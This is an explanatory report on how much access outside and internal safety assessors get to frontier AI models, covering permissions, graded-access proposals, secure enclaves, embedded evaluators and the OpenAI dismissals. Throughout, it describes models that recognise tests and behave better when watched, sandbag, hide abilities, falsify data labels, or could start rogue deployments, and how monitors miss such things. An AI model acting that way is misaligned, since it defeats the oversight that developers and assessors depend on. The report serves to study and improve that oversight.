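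Reading a model's raw chain of thought reveals that it suspects a test only if it writes the suspicion down. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned being in a test 0.8 per cent of the time, while its activations suggested unspoken awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the activations associated with recognising tests in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat. The 6.5 per cent figure depends on the researchers interpreting the activations correctly. The suppression experiments depend less on that interpretation, but suppressing the activations may also affect a model in other ways.

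Apollo Research asks for access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning and model versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outside assessors to be able to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested wherever the developer's own staff can. Its general rule is that if a developer relied on some form of access for its internal tests, outsiders should get an equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule because its business is carrying out such tests. But the developers' own experiments support its argument, and the developers would have had little reason to suppress test recognition if ordinary tests were good enough.

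The need for deeper access may grow. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' reasoning. It warns that competition may push developers towards designs without human-readable reasoning. Activations would then be one of the few places left to look for a model's unexpressed suspicion that it is being tested.

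### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) makes the counter-argument in its title. It was published after leading companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and it addresses how to ensure that their evaluations produce useful results. The lie-detection results support the title's claim. An assessor with access to every hidden layer could have certified a model as honest using a detector that scored near-perfectly on familiar lies, even though it was no better than chance at spotting another kind of lie.

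Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read experiments, by asking what was measured and what claims that supports. Goyal and colleagues measured how well probes detect lies that a model was instructed to tell, which supports a claim about that kind of lie. The tests on unfamiliar lies show that the broader claim "this probe detects lying" would have badly misled people.

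Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face breach, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support.

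Anthropic found similar problems with interpretability tools like those it uses in its own safety reports. Its researchers gave the tools' output to an AI agent that had to judge whether some feature of a prompt was causing a model's behaviour. The output helped in some cases, but in others it lacked the relevant information or misled the agent. The output almost always included descriptions of both the feature and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript, but almost never of a causal link between them.

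This evidence is a poor reason for developers to delay deeper access until the methods are better, because researchers improve the methods by using them, and tools that work on a small open model may fail on a frontier one. It is also a poor reason to restrict assessors to outputs, which have the same weakness and, in the case of swapped answers, contain no information. Developers can reasonably ask assessors how they have checked their tools, including on cases unlike those used to train them.

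### When outside tests cannot justify entry

The swapped answers are the clearest experimental example of the circularity problem. Bayes' theorem, in terms of odds, says that

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | fault) ÷ P(evidence | no fault)

In the earlier invented example this ratio was 5, so each independent warning multiplied the odds of a fault by five. If an answer is equally likely whether or not the developer has swapped it, the ratio is 1, and no number of answers changes the odds. If a developer demands evidence of swapping before it shows anyone its activations, more outside testing cannot provide it. Only another kind of evidence, such as an employee's report, could meet the demand.

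Fairness gaps are at the other extreme. An outsider who can ask enough questions can measure them accurately, so a developer can fairly expect some sign of bias before it grants deeper access. Lies fall in between, because transcripts alone can justify a closer look, which could begin with a single hidden layer. Test recognition complicates this, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test gives outsiders a clean record, which the developer can cite as a reason to refuse deeper access.

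Goyal and colleagues' method could estimate which of these cases a particular frontier model resembles, but whoever runs it needs every level of access to the model and the true answers to compare with the probe's. Outsiders can run it on open models and argue by analogy to closed ones. Only the developer of a closed model can measure how much assessors would gain from the access it withholds.

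## How do AI companies decide what their own safety staff can see?

A developer's safety staff could measure how much assessors would gain from deeper access, but they work under access controls too. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. An employee who wants to inspect a training run may have to ask the team whose work she wants to check, and that team can ask her for evidence that exists only in its own records.

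### How internal permissions work

Companies usually start with role-based permission, in which an administrator assigns access rights to a job, such as evaluation engineer, and everyone in that job gets them. A need-to-know rule then divides sensitive projects into compartments, and even people with the right job can open only those they are working on. A safety researcher might therefore be allowed to test every finished model but not know that a particular training run exists.

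Other controls apply to each grant of access. Time-limited access ends on a set date unless someone renews it. Two-person approval prevents any employee from opening the most sensitive material alone. Logging records who opened what and when, which discourages misuse and helps the company reconstruct how a leak happened.

In a June 2024 post on the security of its research infrastructure, OpenAI described an internal service called AccessManager, which sends each access request to the people authorised to decide it. The service can require several approvals and can set access to expire. Access to the storage that holds research models' weights requires more than one approval.

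Companies also limit copying. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was capping the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. At a hypothetical cap of one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. A 50-megabyte training log could be copied in under a minute, and an employee can simply remember an idea about training. A company that wants to protect ideas therefore has to limit who learns them, and its interests conflict most with those of its safety staff here.

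### What the published frameworks cover

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published a widely used scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
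| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Those hackers' highest-priority operations |

From level 3 upwards, a company has to guard against theft by its own employees. RAND recommended storing model weights in few places and reducing the number of people who can access them, and safety researchers count towards that number like other staff. But RAND also recommended hardened interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it, and most safety research could be done through them.

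Anthropic said in May 2025 that its more than 100 security controls included two-person authorisation for access to model weights. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time did not promise protection against sophisticated insiders. It let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to a designated officer and provided a route to the board for complaints about that officer.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 assigned an internal Safety Advisory Group to judge whether safeguards were sufficient. The group advised the company's leaders, and a board committee oversaw them. Employees could report suspected breaches under a separate policy on raising concerns. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended RAND security levels for particular dangerous abilities, and had internal councils review the company's plans when a model came close to having one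 of them.

These documents mainly cover preventing theft and deciding when a model is safe enough to use. The 2025 versions did not specify who decides whether a safety researcher may open a training run, a helpful-only model or the logs of internal use, or how to appeal a refusal. The complaint procedures at Anthropic and OpenAI would help a refused researcher only if the refusal broke the framework, which would be hard to argue when the framework does not mention such requests.

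Some safety staff do get deep access. Anthropic's researchers altered the activations of Mythos Preview to see how it behaved when it did not recognise a test. At OpenAI, safety researcher Tomek Korbak worked on why the reasoning of the company's Astra models had become harder to monitor, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which he wrote with Wang and Balesni. Neither example shows how the researchers got permission, or whether the company turned down anyone else.

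A researcher's place in the organisation can also affect what she sees. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for these areas all reported to its head of safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A researcher who works within the team that trains a model will probably get its records more easily than one in a separate department, but if she complains about the project, the manager who judges her complaint may be the one running it.

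### One request, step by step

The following case is invented.

1. A safety researcher compares two checkpoints from a training run. Both behave better when a test is obvious, but the later one has stopped mentioning tests in its raw chain of thought. She suspects that something in training has penalised it for doing so.
2. The run is in its own compartment because the company considers its design a trade secret. She may send prompts to the checkpoints but may not open the reward records, which show what the training system rewarded.
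3. She asks the team in charge of the run for permission to read them. Its leader wants to know which part of the training is at fault and what evidence she has.
4. Only the reward records could answer the first question. For the second, she sends transcripts from both checkpoints. The leader replies, reasonably, that the later model writes shorter reasoning about everything, so it may mention tests less for that reason alone.
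5. The request stays open while the run finishes. After 30 days the company deletes the detailed records to save storage.
6. Another team starts building the next model from this one.

Although the team leader has not lied or hidden anything, he is the wrong person to decide, because granting the request might delay his run and refusing it has no downside for him.

One alternative is default read access, which would let safety staff read the logs and test results of every run without asking, on a system that records what they open and blocks downloads. The researcher could then have checked the reward records on the day she became suspicious. She might even have found the problem by browsing, before she suspected anything, whereas the other rules considered here help only someone who already knows what to ask for.

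The drawback of default access is that more people learn the company's secrets. Suppose 40 people work in the compartment, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking its contents in a given year. The yearly risk is 0.04 per cent. Adding 20 equally trustworthy safety researchers raises it to 0.06 per cent. That amounts to one extra leak every 5,000 years on average, though a 50 per cent increase sounds alarming to the person responsible for the compartment. The true probabilities could be much higher, especially if a foreign government is trying to recruit staff, so a company might still exclude its most valuable design documents from default access.

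An independent approver from outside the training team would keep the leader's conflict of interest out of the decision. But if the approver sees only the request and the leader's objection, the researcher still has to prove her case without the records. The approver has to be able to read the records, much as a judge can read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may have it. The approver also needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a problem in the reward records, and must report to a manager who is not waiting for the model to ship.

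To prevent delays, the company could grant access automatically unless someone refuses the request in writing within, say, five working days. Suppose safety staff make 20 requests a year, and the teams approve eight, refuse four and never answer the other eight. The deadline would grant the eight unanswered requests but not change the four refusals, and teams may begin to refuse requests that they would once have ignored. An attacker who has taken over a researcher's account could also get access by waiting five days, so the company should at least check with the researcher in person before the system grants access.

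I would not apply any one of these rules to everything. A sensible company could give safety staff read access to logs and test results by default, require an independent approver for design documents and weights, and set a deadline for the approver's answer. A missed deadline should never count as permission to copy the weights, because a mistake there can't be undone.

### What compartments protect and what they hide

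Compartments limit the damage one person can do. If each employee can open only two of a company's ten secret projects, a stolen password exposes two projects instead of all ten. Compartments also make a leak easier to trace, because the company has to question 40 people instead of several thousand.

Their main cost to safety is that the evidence of a problem may lie in several compartments. Suppose a fault becomes clear only to someone who reads m different records together, and a researcher has probability p of being able to open each one. If these permissions are independent, the chance that she can open them all is

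P(sees the whole pattern) = pᵐ

If a researcher has a 50 per cent chance of being able to open each of three records, the chance of being able to open all three is 12.5 per cent. Among 20 such researchers, the chance that at least one can open all three is about 93 per cent, so moderate restrictions do little harm. If the chance for each record falls to 20 per cent, the chance of being able to open all three falls to 0.8 per cent for one researcher and about 15 per cent for at least one of the 20. These figures assume that permissions are independent, which real permissions are not. People who can open one record of a project can often open the others, which helps when the fault lies within that project, but a fault that spans two projects may be invisible to everyone.

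The warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach were scattered among different staff over several weeks. Access controls may not have contributed to the failure to connect them, since busy people also miss patterns in records they can all read.

Better access would not have been enough if managers did not act on what staff told them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress, citing The New York Times, said two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The members complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to Congress.

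An automated monitor could look for patterns across compartments without showing their contents to more people. It might read every log and send safety staff only the suspicious passages. OpenAI reported in October that when it replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what had happened, and a replay does not show how many false alarms the monitors would raise in ordinary use. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks in July and August and found vulnerabilities in the older version they examined, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI told METR that it had patched those affecting the live system, which METR had not checked.

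### The dismissals at OpenAI

Safety staff also need to know whom they may tell about what they see. On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the report but does not name the organisation.

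Korbak, one of the three, had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI did not publicly describe what the three researchers had shared.

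The investigation reportedly began after The Information published an article in September about Astra's design, which was said to improve the model's performance but make its reasoning less visible. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relayed a later Wall Street Journal report. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

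The company had cause to worry about insiders. The dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had also fired two researchers in 2024 for alleged leaking. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

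The three researchers fired in 2026 published their account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also deny going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

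Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she told them she no longer needed it and asked them to. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes. If this is accurate, giving her access with an expiry date would have prevented the episode.

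METR's report on the breach came out before the firings, so it cannot settle the dispute. But in it, Wijk and colleagues identify Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, as a contractor for METR on the investigation. OpenAI staff therefore had a legitimate reason to discuss the breach with him, though not necessarily the design of a new model.

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that during the investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule against sharing sensitive information without having settled what its contact person may tell an investigator it has invited in. The disappearing messages gave OpenAI grounds for suspicion and may have destroyed the best evidence that the conversations were harmless. Outsiders cannot judge the case without knowing what the three shared,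 and if that information was confidential, OpenAI has a reason not to disclose it.

Whoever is right, staff who cannot tell which conversations got their colleagues fired will probably avoid more conversations than the rules require, including some that an outside assessor needs. The people who wrote the letter have an obvious interest in making this argument, but OpenAI could answer it without revealing secrets by publishing the rules it says were clear. Such rules could name the approved channels, list what a contact person may share without asking, and identify someone who can quickly decide other cases.

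Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three people it had fired had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November.

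## How do proposals for graded access work?

OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about whether the company had clear rules for dealing with outsiders. Under graded access, a developer sets such rules in advance by defining levels of access, each with its own conditions and safeguards. An assessor can start with limited access and gain more. This avoids the circularity problem only if the assessor can qualify for each level without evidence available only at that level.

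### The minimum that the research needs

Structured access lets outsiders use a model through an interface that controls what they can do, to prevent them from misusing or copying it. Bucknall and Trager (2023) applied this idea to safety research in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They held that researchers should get the minimum access sufficient for their work. To find out what access that was, they analysed published papers and interviewed AI researchers.

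Researchers who tested what a model could do mostly needed to send it many prompts, preferably after some fine-tuning. Those who studied how a model arrives at its answers often needed to read and change its internal states. Some researchers had dropped projects because they lacked access. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research interfaces that provide token probabilities, fine-tuning and more information about each model. They also recommended that developers keep old versions available, so that researchers could continue studying a model after its successor came out.

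Giving assessors only the access they need limits the damage from a leak, but someone has to determine what they need before the research starts. This is easy for a fairness gap, which an assessor can measure from the model's outputs. But an assessor looking for concealed deception may discover only halfway through that she needs the model's internal activations.

Bucknall and Trager would offer these features at least to "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". Applicants could meet both conditions without already knowing of a fault in the model. But if the developer decides which projects are relevant, it can still refuse access to researchers with unwelcome questions.

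### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed three Access Levels, which cover an assessor's access to the model, the information they receive, and the time they have. They discuss safeguards for outside access in general but do not assign specific safeguards to each level, so the division in the last row is approximate.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
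| Model access | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only models, raw chains of thought and a switch for the safety classifiers | Adds token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, classifier responses and fine-tuning on the assessor's own data | Adds all activations, fine-tuning towards any goal the assessor sets and direct access to the classifiers |
| Information supplied | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | Adds deployment settings and the detailed methods of internal tests | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the company's own staff access rules |
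| Time allowed | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Safeguards | Non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of the assessor's activity | Also a controlled interface or secure enclave | Also keeping the weights on the developer's servers, with assessors working remotely or on site |

Charnock and colleagues consider Access Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and developers had already provided several parts of it. OpenAI, for example, had offered token probabilities and fine-tuning on users' own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had shown the British and American government institutes how their safety classifiers worked. Access Level 3 was more speculative. As of January 2026, no outside assessor had tried white-box access on a closed model.

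The levels differ less in the time they allow. Charnock and colleagues say assessors at Access Level 1 have too little time to design new tests or rerun old ones, yet they set the same minimum of 20 business days for Access Levels 1 and 2.

An assessor can qualify for a higher level of access without evidence of a fault. Charnock and colleagues suggest Access Level 1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and Access Level 2 for models with a significant jump in capability. Access Level 3 might suit an even larger jump, or a model whose release depends on the assessment.

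The main weakness is the reliance on someone measuring the jump in capabilities. A model that hides its abilities during tests could be mistaken for a minor update and stay at Access Level 1, where the assessor cannot do the fine-tuning that might reveal them. The developer also chooses the level, and Charnock and colleagues leave the exact conditions for deeper access to future work.

### Four levels of confidence

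An assessor can have excellent access to one model and still know little about the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues therefore grade assessments by how much confidence they support. Their four AI Assurance Levels range from a short test of one system to continuous checking that should withstand a company's attempts to deceive the assessor.

| AI Assurance Level | Duration | What the assessor does | What could still escape notice |
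|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests one system through an interface and relies heavily on the company's statements | Any intentional concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months or more | Uses grey-box access, repeats some of the company's tests, samples its logs and interviews staff | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years | Has white-box access to all models, monitors them continuously and may examine any decision | Deception by people who have compromised the monitoring |
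| 4: very high | Continuous | Works alongside other independent teams, checks the hardware and makes unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend Assurance Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate that assessments would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at Level 1, $1 million or more at Level 2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels, but they call these figures very uncertain. In January 2026, they considered Level 3 very difficult at best and Level 4 infeasible. They thought heavy investment might make Level 3 possible in early 2027 and Level 4 possible in late 2027.

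At the two lower levels, assessors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A company that hides a training run could therefore receive the same clean report at Assurance Level 2 as an honest one, so that report does not justify refusing a deeper assessment.

Brundage and colleagues base the level of assessment on how much harm an error could do and how strong the company's incentives are to cut corners. An outsider can judge both without seeing any internal records. But they do not settle which companies should undergo which level, so a developer could accept the principle and still decline every assessment above the lowest level.

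From Assurance Level 2 upwards, assessors would also need accreditation and would have to meet stricter independence rules, including a waiting period for people who move between a developer and an assessor. At Assurance Level 3, someone other than the company they assess would have to pay them.

Accreditation could shut out new groups that have no record of assessing AI systems. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a lead assessor bring in subcontractors for particular subjects, so that newcomers could build a record without first getting their own access.

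### Matching safeguards to access

Hurel and colleagues' report for the Royal United Services Institute's task force adopted the three Access Levels and added a way to choose safeguards. Its matrix lists types of access, such as sending prompts or reading a model's internals, and rates how much each contributes to risks such as theft. When an assessor asks for a type of access, the developer looks up which risks are high for that type and picks protections against them.

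Hurel and colleagues rate reading a model's internals as high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Changing the internals gets the highest rating overall, since someone could insert a backdoor. Sending prompts is among the least risky types of access, but they rate the risk of someone getting past the model's safeguards as high. They base the ratings on published research, reported incidents and expert opinion, and call them indicative.

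Under this framework, an assessor would have to pass a security check before getting access, and its staff might need vetting. The assessor can meet both requirements without knowing anything about the model. The framework also includes need-to-know approval, under which assessors should request only what their evaluation requires. The circularity problem could return if developers expected a list of files, so developers should let assessors define what they need by the question they are investigating.

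Hurel and colleagues found in May 2026 that access decisions were still ad hoc. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports broad academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible. It also describes a gap between what is technically possible and what anyone has put in place, and does not settle which kinds of access suit which evaluations.

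### Inspecting a model without taking it away

Assessors can study a model in several ways without receiving a copy of its weights. These methods differ in which parts of the model the assessor can see and which parts of the tests the developer can see.

With an on-site terminal, the assessor visits the developer's office and works on a company computer that records her activity and blocks copying. The terminal may give her any level of access, up to the model's weights. The developer can watch every test, so it could later train its models to pass them.

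In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site work for its security but call it unfeasible for now, because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying and no international body exists to send them. Voluntary visits, like those to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, are easier to arrange. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most earlier outside evaluations were done without access to developers' live internal systems, which embedded assessors can use on site or remotely.

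A remote interface to internals works much like an ordinary connection to a model, except that the reply includes selected internal information, such as token probabilities or the activations of one layer. The developer runs the model on its own server, sees every prompt the assessor sends, and decides what to return. The assessor never receives the weights, although Charnock and colleagues warn that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Outsiders have used such interfaces to get token probabilities from closed frontier models, but full access to activations is part of Access Level 3, which is untested.

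A developer can also run the assessor's code on its own machines. For example, the assessor might write a probe to detect deception from the model's activations. The developer runs the probe, removes any trade secrets from the output and sends the rest to the assessor. This allows almost any white-box analysis while the weights stay on the developer's machines.

However, the assessor has to show the developer her code and trust that the developer ran it on the right model. A digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the model file, can confirm that the developer used the model it declared, but not that customers or staff are using the same one.

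A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to keep a model secret from its assessors and the test questions secret from the developer. Their method has five main steps:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. Its only extra power is to switch the enclave off.
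2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, and each party checks that it matches software they trust.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The assessor uploads the questions and the test code.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide sections, as long as those sections use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
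5. When both parties approve, the test runs and the results go to whichever of them they have agreed on.

In a small trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of data. The new trial used a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time a proprietary model had been run on another organisation's private test in an enclave. The questions came from a reserve held by the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at the auditing nonprofit AVERI encrypted the questions and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate private test of harmful content in a local context.

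The trial still required AVERI to trust Google. The team could not replace all of Google's proprietary functions with open ones, so AVERI had to accept some code nobody outside Google could inspect. The enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the evidence about the enclave's software. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to address them.

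The trial was also a black-box test, in which AVERI received answers but no activations. The developer could not learn the questions, which makes a good score more meaningful. An enclave could in principle run white-box tests too. However, it would be awkward for an open-ended search, in which the assessor changes the next test after seeing the last result, because both parties have to approve all new code. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were already the main bottleneck, while the encryption slowed the computer by less than 5 per cent.

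This trial used one protected chip, but larger models will need many working together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away, and warned that existing chips might not withstand determined attackers. Another method, computing on data without decrypting it, would not depend on a protected chip, but Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposed publishing signed results from enclaves in a public registry, so that users could check that the model they were using had passed.

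Enclaves change what an assessor must prove to get her test approved. She must show that her code will not leak the model, which she can do without having seen the model or knowing what the test will find.

### When should an assessor look deeper?

Even with secure methods, someone has to decide which models get the deepest inspection. In a hypothetical example, suppose a developer trains 12 models a year, and one of them deceives its testers without leaving any sign in its outputs. Suppose also that this model has a 60 per cent chance of being among the three most capable. An assessor can test all 12 from outside but has time for only three white-box inspections, each with an 80 per cent chance of exposing the deception if the model is deceptive.

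| What triggers an inspection | Chance of inspecting the deceptive model | Chance of finding the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion based on outside tests | 0% | 0% |
| Capability: the three most capable models | 60% | 48% |
| Fixed schedule: the newest model every four months | 25% | 20% |
| Random selection of three models | 25% | 20% |

Suspicion cannot be the only trigger for deeper access, because it misses a deceptive model that gives no outside sign. It would be the best trigger if an employee reported the model, so an assessor should keep some time free for such reports.

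Selecting models by capability works best, and it also directs inspections to the models that could do the most harm. But the result depends on the 60 per cent assumption and on test scores that reflect what the models can do. A deceptive model that deliberately underperforms might never reach the top three, and the assessor would then have no chance of finding it. If she inspected the top two and drew the third at random from the other ten, she would have an 8 per cent chance of finding even that model, but she would inspect one fewer highly capable model.

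Inspections on a fixed schedule are easy to plan for, and nobody has to argue that each one is justified. A fixed schedule works as well as random selection if the developer is honest, but a dishonest developer could arrange for a troubling model to appear just after an inspection. Schedules are better suited to things that change slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically. They also propose that an assessment expire when the system changes materially, though nobody has agreed on how large a change counts as material.

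Random selection is the hardest method for a developer to plan around, and the assessor does not have to justify the choice of model. But a 20 per cent chance of finding a deceptive model is still low. If one appeared every year, the chance of finding at least one in three years would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent.

Random selection is more powerful for records, because an assessor can read far more transcripts than she can inspect models. If one transcript in 200 contains clear evidence of deception, reading 600 at random gives her a chance of

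1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

of seeing at least one. She does not have to name a file or explain what she expects to find in it. She does have to recognise deception when she reads it, and the records have to be genuine, which some were not in the Hugging Face case.

The best plan for this assessor is probably to choose most of the models she inspects by capability and at least one at random, and to sample the transcripts of every model. But she can choose only from the models the developer has told her about.

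Brundage and colleagues propose tracking computing power to look for undeclared models. If a company's chips did 100 units of work in three months and its declared activities account for only 85, an assessor can ask about the other 15 without knowing what they were for. Brundage and colleagues consider this method technically hard to do well, and expect assessors at the lower levels to take companies' figures on trust. An undeclared model could therefore avoid all four triggers until an assessor reaches Assurance Level 3.

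## What access do assessors get when they work inside a company?

A developer can leave a model off the list it gives an assessor, but it would struggle to hide that model for long from someone who works in the same building as the people training it. Embedded assessment may therefore ease the circularity problem, because the assessor can find out what records exist as she works and doesn't have to name every one she needs at the start. This depends on how much she can see without asking, which OpenAI closely controlled in the pilots it announced in November 2026.

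### Finding out what to ask for

Suppose an assessor is checking whether a company's monitors catch misbehaving agents. She reads a week of alerts and notices that none came from one group of computers. An engineer explains that those computers run a prototype the monitors don't cover yet. She asks for the prototype's logs, which she couldn't have requested in advance because she didn't know the prototype existed.

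*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper led by researchers at the think tank GovAI, counts this freedom to follow up unexpected findings among the main benefits of working inside a company. Its best evidence comes from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The paper calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that outsiders cannot use, so testing Claude through its public interface would not have revealed them.

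In an ordinary pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version and could see the model's chain of thought on only two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but in 41 to 51 per cent of samples it mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

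An assessor inside the company could see what the model did during ordinary internal work, when it had less reason to suspect a test. She could also examine things that no test of a finished model covers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model might start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor long before release. Many risks also depend on how the company operates, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and what staff do after an alert.

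Slow approvals also limit what an assessor can investigate. If each request takes a week to answer, and each answer reveals what to ask for next, an assessor on a six-week visit can follow at most six leads in a row. If the developer approves four requests in five, the chance that it approves all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. An employee who can open the same records herself might follow all six leads in a day. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had a milder version of this problem, because they needed three visits to get enough transcripts.

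Working on site can also make developers more willing to share. The GovAI paper argues that a company can protect sensitive systems better when assessors use them in its own offices. Having access already arranged can also save time after an incident, because nobody has to negotiate it and the assessors already know the systems. But assessors may overhear or come across secrets unrelated to their work. The paper suggests keeping them physically apart from unrelated projects and limiting what they can take away, though this separation also makes them less likely to discover a problem that nobody told them about.

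The usual model for embedded assessment is the resident inspector at a nuclear power plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at the plants it oversees, and federal rules entitle them to the same access as regular plant employees. Supporters of embedded assessment can point out that a dangerous industry has operated with outside inspectors on site for decades. The GovAI paper adds examples from banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. Critics of the AI pilots can also use the comparison, because a plant operator doesn't choose its inspectors or decide which parts of the plant they may visit.

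### What company leaders promised in September

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he described as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. According to the GovAI paper, he committed to a continuing arrangement. He also argued for slowing the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step, which makes sense because a promise to train models more slowly is hard to check from outside.

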